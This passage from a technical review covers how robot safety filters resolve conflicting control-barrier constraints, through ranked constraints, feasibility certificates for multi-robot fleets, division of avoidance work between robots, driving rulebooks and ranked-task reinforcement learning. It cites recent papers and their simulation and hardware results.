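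Giving the top constraint slack too would keep the program solvable but would not make the robot safe. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) shows that when several robots must yield to one another, limited braking leaves some slack that no increase in the penalty removes. Its method compensates by enlarging the safety margin in advance, so that the robots stay within the original safe set despite the slack.

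Some conflicts may not need a ranking. If two circular regions are the only hazards and commands are unlimited, their conditions can conflict only on the line between the two centres, where the normals are exactly opposite. Elsewhere, conflict depends on the command limits and on how fast α₂ requires the robot to leave region 2. Lee and colleagues can choose α₁ and α₂ freely in their proof that conflicts can occur, and a steep enough α₂ requires more than the robot can do. A gentler α₂ would remove some of these conflicts, but the robot would take longer to leave.

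A filter also applies its ranking one moment at a time, so the robot may end up in a conflict that it could have avoided by slowing down earlier. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) ranks whole sequences of commands instead. It calls a sequence "blameworthy" if another sequence could have reached a higher-priority safe set.

### Stricter rankings in 2025 and 2026

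*Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) applies the relaxed form to a robot arm working beside a person. The barrier for the person's hand has slack, but the one for the head does not. In 40 runs on a real robot, the arm consistently moved away when the head approached. It also reacted quickly to a fast-moving hand, but a slow-moving hand could touch it. Such contact may be acceptable, or even useful, when the person and the robot are working together.

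They also simulated an arm with three approaching obstacles, in ten runs at each of three levels of difficulty. The arm sometimes hit the higher-priority obstacles without slack, but never hit the top-ranked one with it. In the hardest scenarios, the average tracking error was 0.70 with slack and 0.40 without. The two lower ranks still relied on squared penalties, with weights of 500 and 250. If two constraints such as u ≥ 1 and u ≤ 0 had these weights, the filter would violate the one with the larger weight by a third.

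The controller in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) first finds the smallest total relaxation that makes the constraints feasible, then looks for the command closest to the proposed one. This removes the need to balance safety against the task. The paper reports that a version with both goals in one program matched the two-step controller's performance only after careful tuning. The largest test cases had 979 possible collisions to avoid, either with obstacles or between parts of the robot's own body. The method weights all of these equally, so it does not rank one hazard above another.

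The method of Arnström and Garofalo works from the top rank down, and at each rank it keeps only those remaining commands that violate that rank's constraints least. The final set always meets the top-ranked constraints if any command can. If all the constraints are compatible, the set contains exactly the commands that meet them all. The method uses weights only to trade off constraints that share a rank.

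Solving a program for every rank takes time, so Arnström and Garofalo adapted a solver to reuse its work from one rank to the next. They tested it on a simulated car whose controller planned 30 steps ahead. The six ranks were, from highest to lowest, the steering limit, the tyre-slip limit, the road edges and three obstacles. The controller resolved the conflicts within its 10-millisecond cycle, and changing the order of the obstacles changed the car's path. The controller was predictive rather than barrier-based, but the solver can also handle barrier conditions because they are linear in the command. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) applies the same rule to conflicting barrier conditions, fixing the best achievable slack at each level before addressing the lowest-ranked preference.

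Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, tried a strict ranking on a real arm with seven joints, which a person would hold by a handle. Collision avoidance and the limits on the joints had no slack. Below them came three ranks:

1. Preserve the forces that the original controller would produce at the handle.
2. Limit the arm's kinetic energy, with slack.
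3. Preserve the rest of the original controller's command.

In one test, the arm's target position suddenly moved by 0.2 m. The hierarchical controller left the forces at the handle unchanged but let the energy exceed its limit, while a single program with a hard energy limit kept the energy within bounds but changed the forces. In a second test, with an oscillating virtual force of up to 25 N, Luo and colleagues also swapped the first two ranks. The arm then stayed within its energy limit but no longer preserved the forces at the handle. The ranking therefore determined which requirement the controller relaxed, without any weight between the two.

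Preserving the forces and torques at the handle also fixes six of the arm's seven degrees of freedom, so the controller had only one left for the lower-ranked goal of reducing the energy. The method still needs at least one command that meets all the constraints without slack. To keep the arm out of states where no such command exists, Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the person holding it, for instance through a virtual-reality headset.

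## Robot fleets: finding the constraint that causes the conflict

A designer can rank two or three hazards by hand. In a fleet, every pair of robots that could collide adds a constraint, so ten robots can have 45 constraints and thirty can have 435. The list changes whenever two robots move into or out of range of each other. There is also usually no reason to rank the pairs, since a collision between robots 2 and 9 is no worse than one between robots 3 and 7.

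Careful barrier design doesn't remove the problem. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that three robots can be bound to come too close while every pairwise barrier is still positive. For example, suppose robots must stay 1 m apart and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. One robot stands still while two others approach it from opposite sides at 0.5 m/s, each 8.3 cm from the 1 m limit. If the middle robot backs away from one of them at full acceleration while that one brakes, the gap between them shrinks by only 6.3 cm. But this moves it toward the other robot, which would need 12.5 cm to stop even if the middle robot stayed still, and there is no time to swerve.

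Wu and colleagues also simulated warehouses with up to 32 robots and with people who ignored them. In four scenarios, the robots violated a required distance 466 times, and each time, at least one robot involved had faced conflicting constraints within the previous second.

When constraints conflict, a standard solver reports only that it found no solution. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) presents a test that also identifies the constraints responsible.

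### Demand and supply

Let u be the list of all the robots' commands, and let each constraint k have the form Aₖ·u ≥ cₖ. Give the constraints weights λₖ that are at least zero and add up to 1. Sah and Keshavan define the feasibility reserve as

min over weights λ of [ max over permitted u of (Σ λₖAₖ)·u − Σ λₖcₖ ]

The first term is the supply, the most that the actuators can contribute in the weighted direction. The second is the demand, the amount the constraints require under the same weights. Each robot chooses its own command, so the supply is a sum with one term per robot. The constraints are jointly feasible exactly when the reserve is at least zero.

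The proof follows the earlier one for the weighting test, but considers only permitted commands. If no permitted command meets every constraint, the same kind of separating boundary gives weights for which demand exceeds supply. The earlier test needed only weights that cancel the normals, because any other weights have infinite supply when commands are unlimited.

The reserve also equals the largest margin by which a single permitted command can meet every condition, which is the quantity Tan and Dimarogonas compute. Writing the reserve with weights shows where a shortfall comes from.

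Take a single command with |u| ≤ 1 and the constraints u ≥ 0.5 and u ≤ −0.2. The second is the same as −u ≥ 0.2, so the normals are 1 and −1. With weights λ and 1 − λ,

- the supply is |2λ − 1|
- the demand is 0.5λ + 0.2(1 − λ)

Supply minus demand is smallest at λ = ½, where the supply is zero and the demand is 0.35, so the reserve is −0.35. The best compromise, u = 0.15, misses both constraints by 0.35. Raising the command limit from 1 to 10 does not change these results, because the normals still cancel at equal weights and the supply remains zero.

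In the closing wedge from the earlier section, stronger actuators do help. With both velocity components limited to 1.5 m/s, the worst weights are 0.375 and 0.625. They give a supply of 0.75 and a demand of 1, so the reserve is −0.25. Each 0.1 m/s increase in the limit adds 0.05 to the reserve, which reaches zero at 2 m/s.

Retuning α changes only the demand, since α affects the offsets and not the normals. Sah and Keshavan note an exception for high-order barriers, where an earlier gain that depends on other parts of the state can rotate the normal. This effect fades as the barrier approaches zero, which is when it would be most useful.

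Robots can sometimes meet all their constraints even when the supply is zero. In an example from Sah and Keshavan, robots stand at the corners of a regular polygon. Each can accelerate only along its heading, which is at right angles to the line from the centre to the robot. With equal weights, each robot's normals cancel along its heading, so the supply is zero however strong the motors are. But the robots are at rest and far enough apart, so they can meet every constraint by staying where they are.

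### Naming the pair behind a conflict

When the reserve is negative, the constraints with positive weight cannot all hold, regardless of the other constraints, so they form a certificate of conflict. Sah and Keshavan prove that, as in Helly's theorem, some worst weighting gives positive weight to at most d + 1 constraints, where d is the fleet's number of command dimensions. For example, ten robots with one command dimension each may have 45 constraints, but at most 11 are needed to certify a conflict.

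To see why, suppose a worst weighting uses at least m + 2 constraints, where m is the number of command dimensions. Keeping the combined normal fixed imposes m equations on any change of the weights, and keeping their total at 1 imposes one more. Since there are more weights than equations, some nonzero change satisfies them all. This change leaves the supply the same and alters the demand at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, or moving one way or the other would lower the reserve below its minimum. The weights can therefore shift until one reaches zero, which removes a constraint from the certificate. Repeating this step leaves at most m + 1 constraints.

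In simulations, the certificates were much smaller than this. Sah and Keshavan used vehicles that move in a plane but accelerate only along their heading, so each had one command. The vehicles started at random points in a 5.2 m square and drove to random goals, which made their paths cross. The filter required every pair within 2.4 m of each other to stay at least 0.6 m apart. From runs with 6 to 16 vehicles, the researchers collected 52 states in which the constraints had no solution. Each state involved 8 to 78 pairs.

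Relaxing the pair named by the certificate restored feasibility in 94% of these states. In the other three, a second certificate appeared after the first pair was relaxed. Sah and Keshavan also tried relaxing the closest pair, the pair with the lowest barrier, and the pair with the lowest value of ψ, which takes speed into account. These rules worked in only 4–6% of cases. The first two are the same rule here because all the vehicles were the same size.

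Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because a rule can succeed only by picking a pair that has weight in the certificate. Relaxing any other pair leaves the certificate intact, so the conflict remains. In one state with ten vehicles and 24 pairs, the certificate contained a single pair, which a random choice would have found 4% of the time. The simple rules were therefore hardly better than guessing.

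The certificates contained 1.4 pairs on average, so more than half must have contained just one. In those cases, the two vehicles cannot meet their own condition within their acceleration limits, even with no other vehicles present. Wu and colleagues call this a single-constraint failure and reserve "conflict" for constraints that are each feasible alone. Their barriers allow for braking distance, and 98% of the unsolvable programs in their simulations were conflicts in this sense. Sah and Keshavan's barriers do not allow for acceleration limits, which probably explains why so many of their cases involve only one pair. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence that the certificate finds the source of a failure, but weaker evidence about conflicts between several pairs.

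In all 52 states the supply was positive for every weighting, so sufficiently strong actuators would have restored feasibility each time.

### Dividing the work of avoidance

Many fleets have no central filter. Each robot solves its own small optimization problem, so two robots that must avoid each other have to divide their shared constraint. If the pair must satisfy Aᵢ·uᵢ + Aⱼ·uⱼ ≥ c, robot i can take a share θc and robot j the remaining (1 − θ)c. Any division is safe if both robots meet their shares, because the two inequalities add up to the original one. But a bad division can assign a robot a share it cannot meet.

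Wu and colleagues describe two drones and a person in a line. Drone b flies towards drone a, which hovers in front of the person. With forward accelerations in m/s², the drones must satisfy u_a − u_b ≥ 1, and keeping clear of the person requires u_a ≤ −0.3. If the drones share the first constraint equally, drone a needs u_a ≥ 0.5, so it cannot satisfy both of its constraints. Yet u_a = −0.35 and u_b = −1.4 meet both original conditions, because b brakes hard enough for a to back away from the person.

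No division into non-negative shares gives this answer, because even with a share of zero, a cannot accelerate towards b. If the person were further away and a only had to satisfy u_a ≤ 0.2, giving b the whole constraint would work.

Several methods set each robot's share by a rule. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, give more of the work to the robot in each pair that can manoeuvre more easily, within the limits of what each can do. In simulations with 30 robots of five types, this lowered the rate of unsolvable programs from 3.48% to 1.92%. The rate fell most for robots that could only drive forwards, from 13.47% to 6.62%. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, let neighbouring robots bid for each constraint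 based on the control effort it would require from them. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) makes a similar assignment centrally.

Sah and Keshavan instead compute the shares that maximise the smallest margin across the robots. If each robot's command limits are linear, this takes one linear program. A central computer solves it using the state of the whole fleet and sends out the shares. Each robot then finds the allowed command closest to its own proposal. In one state with eight vehicles and 25 pairs, an equal division left three vehicles without a solution. The optimised shares raised the smallest margin from −0.211 to 0.001, which was just enough to give all eight vehicles a solution.

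They compared the divisions on the same 160 random tasks with 6 to 12 vehicles, using both a fleet of identical vehicles and a mixed fleet whose acceleration limits varied by up to a factor of four.

| Division of constraints | Infeasible steps, identical fleet | Infeasible steps, mixed fleet | Runs with a safety violation, mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By capability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
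| Optimised | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

A central filter that chose all the commands together had no solution in 6.8% and 5.6% of steps, so optimising the shares removed almost all the infeasible steps that decentralising had added. Optimised shares can give slightly fewer infeasible steps than the central filter because the two methods lead the vehicles through different states. The benefit of optimising also grew with the size of the fleet. When a fleet of identical vehicles grew from six to twelve, infeasible steps rose from 27.3% to 68.6% with equal shares, but only from 5.2% to 7.2% with optimised shares.

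The capability rule in this comparison comes from Kim and colleagues, who found it much more useful. A likelier reason for the difference than crowding is that a vehicle with one command has few ways to satisfy the constraints from several neighbours at once. Crowding doesn't fully explain it, since six vehicles in Sah and Keshavan's square are about as dense as Kim and colleagues' 30 robots. The two papers also count failures differently. Kim and colleagues count each robot's program separately, while Sah and Keshavan count the steps at which any program fails, so Sah and Keshavan's rate would be higher even if the robots were equally reliable.

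When no division works, Sah and Keshavan apply the commands from the linear program, which keep the worst margin as high as possible. In the 24 runs where this happened, 10.7% of steps were infeasible, compared with 17.3% when each vehicle relaxed its constraints independently.

Even with optimised shares, the mixed fleet still broke a safety distance in 15% of runs, and Sah and Keshavan have not tested the method on real robots. The reserve also describes only the present instant, so it can be positive now and negative a moment later, after permissible commands have led the robots into a cramped position.

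A positive reserve also doesn't prevent deadlock, in which robots stop safely and wait for one another forever. Rostomyan and colleagues consider robots on straight corridors that cross in one shared zone. Their controller uses a matrix of preferences for which robot in each pair should yield. The preferences affect the robots' speeds before any safety constraint becomes binding, but don't fix the order of crossing. No deadlocked state exists if the matrix and the original controller meet certain conditions. The result relies on the fixed corridors, so it would not apply directly to vehicles that cross an open square.

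### Training robots to avoid crowded encounters

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, try to keep robots out of situations where their safety constraints conflict. They consider small drones and air taxis, which are the harder case because they turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. In one simulation, three air taxis started in a state that was safe for every pair, but they came too close to each other even though all three were trying to avoid it.

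The first of the method's three layers is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots learn from rewards. The policy is meant to keep each robot from meeting several others at once. Choi and colleagues define such a meeting by computing a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can stay clear of another whatever the other does. For drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, this range is 1 m. A single neighbour inside the range is acceptable, because the two can cooperate while the others keep away. Training therefore penalises a robot only when at least two others are inside the range, and the penalty increases as they come closer and approach faster.

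Robots that train under full restrictions from the start can become too cautious, so training begins without a safety filter to let them explore. Halfway through, the filter switches on, and the required distance grows gradually from zero.

The second layer selects the neighbour with the lowest pairwise barrier, which is the one that needs the most urgent correction. The barrier accounts for both robots' speeds, headings and acceleration limits. The third layer is a safety filter that enforces the constraint for this pair alone. It avoids conflicts by ignoring every other neighbour, so a neighbour gets no protection until it becomes the most urgent. The filter also assumes that both robots carry out the same joint correction, which is certain only if each is the other's most urgent neighbour.

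In 25 simulated runs with eight drones, every drone reached its goal and none came too close. DG-PPO, a learned safety method, also brought every drone to its goal, but its drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data. With a filter that used hand-designed barriers, drones were too close in 8.8% of the data, and only 93% reached their goals.

Three real drones then flew through two shared waypoints and landed. They took 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint, so that drone had to come round again. The paper shows one flight for each.

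The air-taxi simulations used estimates of peak demand in the San Francisco Bay Area and a required separation of 1,500 feet. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single route, and in the other, 16 aircraft flew on two crossing routes. Each result is an average over 25 runs.

| Scenario and training | Mean travel time | Too close | At least two others in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|
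| Merging, no safety training | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, no safety training | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was clearly the fastest, but its safety results were more mixed. Compared with filter-only training, it halved the time spent too close in the merging scenario, but at the crossing it did no better than a policy with no safety training.

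A stronger penalty can reduce crowding further, but it can also leave drones reaching fewer of their waypoints. With six drones, penalising every intervention by the filter cut crowded encounters to 6.9% of the data, compared with 15.1% under Choi and colleagues' penalty. Each drone reached an average of 1.74 of its three waypoints, compared with 2.42 under Choi and colleagues' penalty.

Wu and colleagues' results also support training robots to avoid conflicts. The team penalised unsolvable programs while training a policy in one warehouse scenario. Such programs became 18–41% less frequent in all five test scenarios, including one with four times as many robots. The share of runs with a violation fell from 20–70% to 11–65% across the scenarios, with the smallest improvement in the largest fleet, which needed it most.

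### Is the most urgent pair the right one to protect?

Choi and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they do not compare urgency with another way of choosing the pair. Their method differs from DG-PPO and the hand-designed filter in too many other respects for those comparisons to isolate the effect of urgency.

Sah and Keshavan asked which constraint to give up so that the others become feasible, and they found that the closest pair was rarely the one to relax. This is not necessarily evidence against urgency, because Choi and colleagues ask which constraint to enforce, and a pair that is rarely worth giving up could well be the right one to protect.

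The finding does undermine the use of distance to locate a conflict. Two robots driving side by side are close but may need no correction, while two that are further apart and heading straight for each other may need to brake harder than they can. The second pair would be more urgent under Choi and colleagues' barrier. Sah and Keshavan did not test a measure of this kind; their rule based on ψ includes speed but not acceleration limits.

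The two approaches could select the same pair and treat it in opposite ways. When a certificate contains a single pair, those two robots cannot brake or turn away as hard as their barrier requires. They may be the two in most danger of colliding, and relaxing their constraint would make the program solvable by reducing their protection. It is safer to use the certificate as a diagnosis, as Sah and Keshavan's own algorithm does. The algorithm only reports the pair, and it responds to the conflict by changing the shares or maximising the worst margin.

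Urgency is calculated separately for each pair, so it doesn't show when a robot is caught between two others. Backing away from one makes the other more urgent, and the robot may switch back and forth while both close in. Urgency also doesn't reflect how bad a collision would be. That hardly matters among identical air taxis, but in a warehouse a robot about to scrape a shelf could take precedence over another that is slightly further from hitting a person.

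Wu and colleagues plan to add priorities that favour people. Their system already derives each constraint from the kinds of objects involved, so a designer could rank the kinds instead of individual pairs of objects. A single rule that puts people above robots would cover every pair of a person and a robot in a fleet of any size, including robots that join later. The rule would not rank pairs of robots against each other, but the system could still rank those by urgency.

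## Driving rulebooks: rankings with gaps

Ranking people above robots settles some conflicts but leaves others open. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified how such cars should behave using a rulebook, a set of driving rules in which some rules outrank others. They deliberately left some pairs of rules unranked.

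A safety filter checks one command at a time, whereas a rulebook compares whole trajectories. A trajectory here covers everything the car and other road users do during a manoeuvre.

### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies and grows with the violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. Because the rules score trajectories and never exclude them, the car can choose the least bad one even if all of them violate some rule, while a filter with only hard barrier conditions would have no solution.

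Two rules can also share a rank, so the ranking is a preorder, which is like a partial order but allows ties. In examples from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, but the safety of property and the safety of animals are not ranked against each other.

Let r(x) be the score of trajectory x under rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if

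for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y)

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some more important rule less. x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. A trajectory is undominated if no available trajectory is better than it.

Suppose a van has stopped in a car's lane and the next lane is empty. Avoiding a collision outranks both lane keeping and passenger comfort, which are unranked against each other. The car has three options:

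| Trajectory | Collision: impact speed (m/s) | Lane keeping: distance over the line (m) | Comfort: braking beyond a comfortable limit (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Braking hard and swerving are both better than braking gently, because each avoids the collision and breaks only a lower-ranked rule. Braking hard breaks the comfort rule more than swerving does, while swerving breaks the lane rule more. Only a lower collision score could make up for either difference, and both trajectories have a collision score of zero. Neither is at least as good as the other, so both are undominated.

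The rulebook allows lane keeping and comfort, which are unranked, to conflict here, so there are two acceptable outcomes. PoSafeNet, by Wong and colleagues, is stricter and holds that constraints should stay unranked only if they do not interfere with each other. A rulebook still excludes some trade-offs between unranked rules. For example, a car that brakes just as hard and also crosses the line by 0.6 m does worse than either undominated trajectory.

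Giving lane keeping and comfort the same rank would not resolve the deadlock. Only a strictly higher rule can compensate for a violation, so the comparison treats tied and unranked pairs alike. But if the two rules are tied, the designer can merge them into a weighted sum and use it to choose.

### What chooses between undominated trajectories

A car can follow only one trajectory, so where the rulebook doesn't settle the choice, the car needs a criterion from outside it, such as a further ranking, a weighting, or a preference for staying close to the original controller's plan. The choice also has to persist, because a car that replans several times a second could otherwise start to swerve, switch to hard braking and end up doing both.

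At nuTonomy, developers added rankings until the order was complete, and the planner used that order, so the gaps were in the shared specification but not in the software that drove the car. Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to set the safety and liability priorities after a public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest. A company could also start from one basic rulebook and adapt it to each country. Ranking two previously unranked rules never reverses a preference between trajectories that the rulebook already had. Adding a new rule also preserves these preferences if the rule goes below all the others, but could reverse them if it goes anywhere else.

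The best trajectory under a completed ranking is also undominated under the original partial ranking, because any trajectory that was better under the original would still be better after completion. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) relies on this to replace a partial ranking with a complete one before optimising.

The reverse does not hold, and completing the ranking can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose the car has a fourth option, in which it crosses the line by 0.2 m and exceeds the comfortable braking limit by 1 m/s². This option is also undominated. Yet if lane keeping ranks above comfort, the car brakes hard, and if comfort ranks above lane keeping, it swerves. The car never takes the compromise under a complete ranking, but it can if it minimises a weighted sum of the violations. With weights of 5 per metre over the line and 1 per m/s² of excess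 braking, the sum is 3 for braking hard, 3 for swerving and 2 for the compromise.

Censi and colleagues tested how the added rankings affect a planner for a Renault Zoe. When the car had to pass a stationary vehicle, ranking lane keeping above clearance made it stay in its lane and pass too close. The opposite ranking made it cross the lane line to leave enough room.

Another test made a collision unavoidable. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead and were approaching at 1 m/s, one on the wrong side of the road. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. With a single rule against all collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path gave it more distance to brake. With a higher-ranked rule against at-fault collisions, it stayed in its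 lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. To fill this gap in the ranking, an engineer has to decide whether avoiding fault matters more than reducing impact speed.

The production software had about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, far too many to rank one by one. The team expected to sort the rules into about a dozen ordered groups.

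### Priority classes and barriers

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combined ranked driving rules with high-order barriers. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* extended the work later that year. The method sorts the rules into classes, ranks all the classes and treats rules within a class as equally important, so it does not allow unranked pairs.

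The offline version assumes that the car knows in advance how everyone else will move. It works as follows:

1. Turn every rule into a barrier condition and try to drive the whole scenario with all of them enforced, solving a quadratic program at each time step.
2. If any program has no solution, go back to the start and give slack to the rules in the lowest class, with a squared penalty.
3. If this also fails, try other sets of classes. The order depends on the highest class in each set, so with class 1 the lowest, the sets are {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3} and so on.
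4. Stop at the first set that works. Any rule whose slack stayed at zero throughout did not need relaxing.

Xiao and colleagues state that their algorithm finds the best trajectory under the ranking, but step 3 can prevent this. Suppose class 2 is lane keeping and class 1 is a minimum speed. The algorithm tries relaxing lane keeping alone before relaxing both. It could therefore accept a trajectory that crosses the line by 1 m at full speed and never consider one that slows down and crosses by 0.1 m. The second is better under their ranking because it breaks the more important rule less. Even when the algorithm relaxes the right classes, some violations may be larger than necessary, because the optimization trades the squared penalties off against other terms in the objective, as in Lee and colleagues' programs.

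Relaxing the classes cumulatively, as {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ..., avoids the problem with step 3 and takes much less computation. With N classes, the original search may need to try 2ᴺ sets, solving one program per time step for each, and it may repeat the whole search to tune the tracking. In the reported scenarios, each attempt needed about 400 programs, at 0.04 seconds per program. For a dozen classes, the worst case would be 4,096 attempts and about 18 hours, even without tuning. Cumulative relaxation would need at most 13 attempts, or about three and a half minutes.

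In practice, each scenario took only two or three attempts and between half a minute and a minute of computing. A second, online version uses only what the car's sensors detect within 20 m, and it does relax the classes cumulatively. It took about 0.9 seconds per step in Matlab on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a controller that has to react several times a second.

A complete ranking can still give a poor result. In one scenario, a parked car blocked part of the lane, a pedestrian had just got out of it, and another vehicle was driving in the next lane, so the controlled car could not satisfy every rule. After the algorithm relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, the minimum speed, the car stopped behind the parked car and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking because it broke no other rule, but Xiao and colleagues called it undesirable. They then relaxed lane keeping and comfort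 as well, against the ranking, and the car drove past. On a scale from 0 to 1, its violation scores were 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed, and it broke no other rule.

They suggest adding a rule to reach the goal and ranking it above lane keeping. Censi and colleagues' overtaking rulebook already has a rule of this kind, against being blocked by an obstacle, and ranks it above both lane keeping and clearance.

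### What ordered classes lose

Ordered classes always determine what the algorithm relaxes next, while a partial order sometimes does not. To use them, a designer has to make decisions that the partial order left open. In the earlier example, an obstacle outranks the left lane edge, and a noise limit is unranked against both. With ordered classes, the designer must put the noise limit above the obstacle, level with it, between the obstacle and the edge, level with the edge, or below the edge. Each choice adds at least one ranking or tie that nobody intended. For instance, if the noise limit goes between the two, the car has to leave its lane whenever that is the only way to stay quiet.

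In another scenario from Xiao and colleagues, two parked cars and two pedestrians stood along the road. One trajectory kept to the lane but drove so slowly that its violation score for the minimum-speed rule was 0.646. A second crossed the line, which gave it a lane-keeping violation score of 0.124 but lowered the minimum-speed score to 0.111. Neither broke any other rule. Because lane keeping was in a higher class, the first trajectory counted as better, although many drivers would choose the second. If the two rules had been unranked, both trajectories would have been acceptable, and a designer could have used another criterion to choose between them.

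Within a class, the method compares trajectories by their largest violation score, so it picks one even when the rulebook ranks neither above the other. The choice then depends on how the designer scales the scores. In the van example, suppose lane keeping and comfort share a class. If 2 m over the line and 5 m/s² of excess braking each score 1, swerving scores 0.3, braking hard scores 0.6, and the car swerves. If 1 m and 10 m/s² each score 1 instead, swerving scores 0.6, braking hard scores 0.3, and the car brakes.

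A fixed order of classes may also suit some situations better than others. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and reorders the groups for different driving contexts. For example, rules that make the car predictable rank higher where other road users need to understand what it is about to do. Reordering the groups takes less work than re-ranking every pair of rules for each context, but the car has to recognise which context it is in.

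### Rulebooks in 2026

Strict rankings can be too rigid when outcomes are uncertain. A car that always puts collision risk first would allow any amount of discomfort to lower that risk slightly below one in a billion. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a threshold and compares policies only by how far their risk exceeds it. Once the collision risk is below its threshold, the comparison moves to the next rule. Each rule can also have its own measure of risk, such as the average violation or the average over the worst few per cent of cases.

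The algorithm handles the rules from the top down and divides the space of possible policies into boxes. It computes the risk at the centre of each box, uses a known limit on how fast the risk can change to bound it in the rest of the box, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best policy. It can start on one rank before it has solved the previous one exactly. If it runs out of time, it returns the best policy found so far, with a proven bound on how far the risk at each rank could be from its optimum. Wongpiromsarn applied it to a simulated highway merge with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. As with Tan and Dimarogonas's cubes, the number of boxes can grow exponentially.

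*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole ranking into a single optimization problem to reduce computing time. The controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency, and plans three seconds ahead. All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, and the squared penalties differ between tiers by orders of magnitude. The controller replans every 100 milliseconds. Solving took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104.

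The researchers acknowledge that these weights favour the higher tiers but do not guarantee their priority, unlike the strict hierarchical programs described earlier. The rules in a tier also share one slack variable, so once one rule needs slack, the controller can violate every other rule in that tier by the same amount without further penalty. In their formulas, the same slack covers both excess speed in metres per second and distance from the route in metres, so the units again affect the trade-off.

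They tested the controller in 150 scenarios recorded from real traffic and compared it with a replay of the human drivers' actions. Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in the replay. But it fell by 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces where cars cannot drive, 2.3 for the speed limit and 2.1 for staying in the drivable area, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

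### Ranked constraints in reinforcement learning

A ranking can also guide the training of a controller. *LPPG-RL*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, introduces the problem with a car changing lanes, which must, in order of priority, avoid collisions, keep to its lane and regulate its speed. The experiments use a simulated agent moving around a flat map instead of a car. The agent must stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority.

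For each task i, the method computes a gradient gᵢ, the change in the policy's parameters that most improves that task. Among the updates d with gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every task, so that a small step makes none of them worse, it takes the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked task. The geometry is the same as in a safety filter, with gradients as constraint normals and all offsets equal to zero. Qiu and colleagues compute the update with Dykstra's algorithm. It took 0.93 milliseconds in the smallest problem, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver, but lost this advantage with 100 goals.

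The conditions are always jointly feasible because d = 0 meets them all, but the agent learns nothing from an update of zero. The update is zero when some non-negative weighting cancels the gradients and gives the lowest-ranked task a positive weight. The method therefore picks a random cut-off in the ranking at each update and ignores the tasks below it. If the update is still zero, it moves the cut-off further up. Lower-ranked tasks may then get worse to improve higher-ranked ones, but not the other way round.

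The table gives average returns after a million training steps, where higher is better. LPA and LPPO are earlier methods for ranked tasks.

| Method | Stay within the boundary | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
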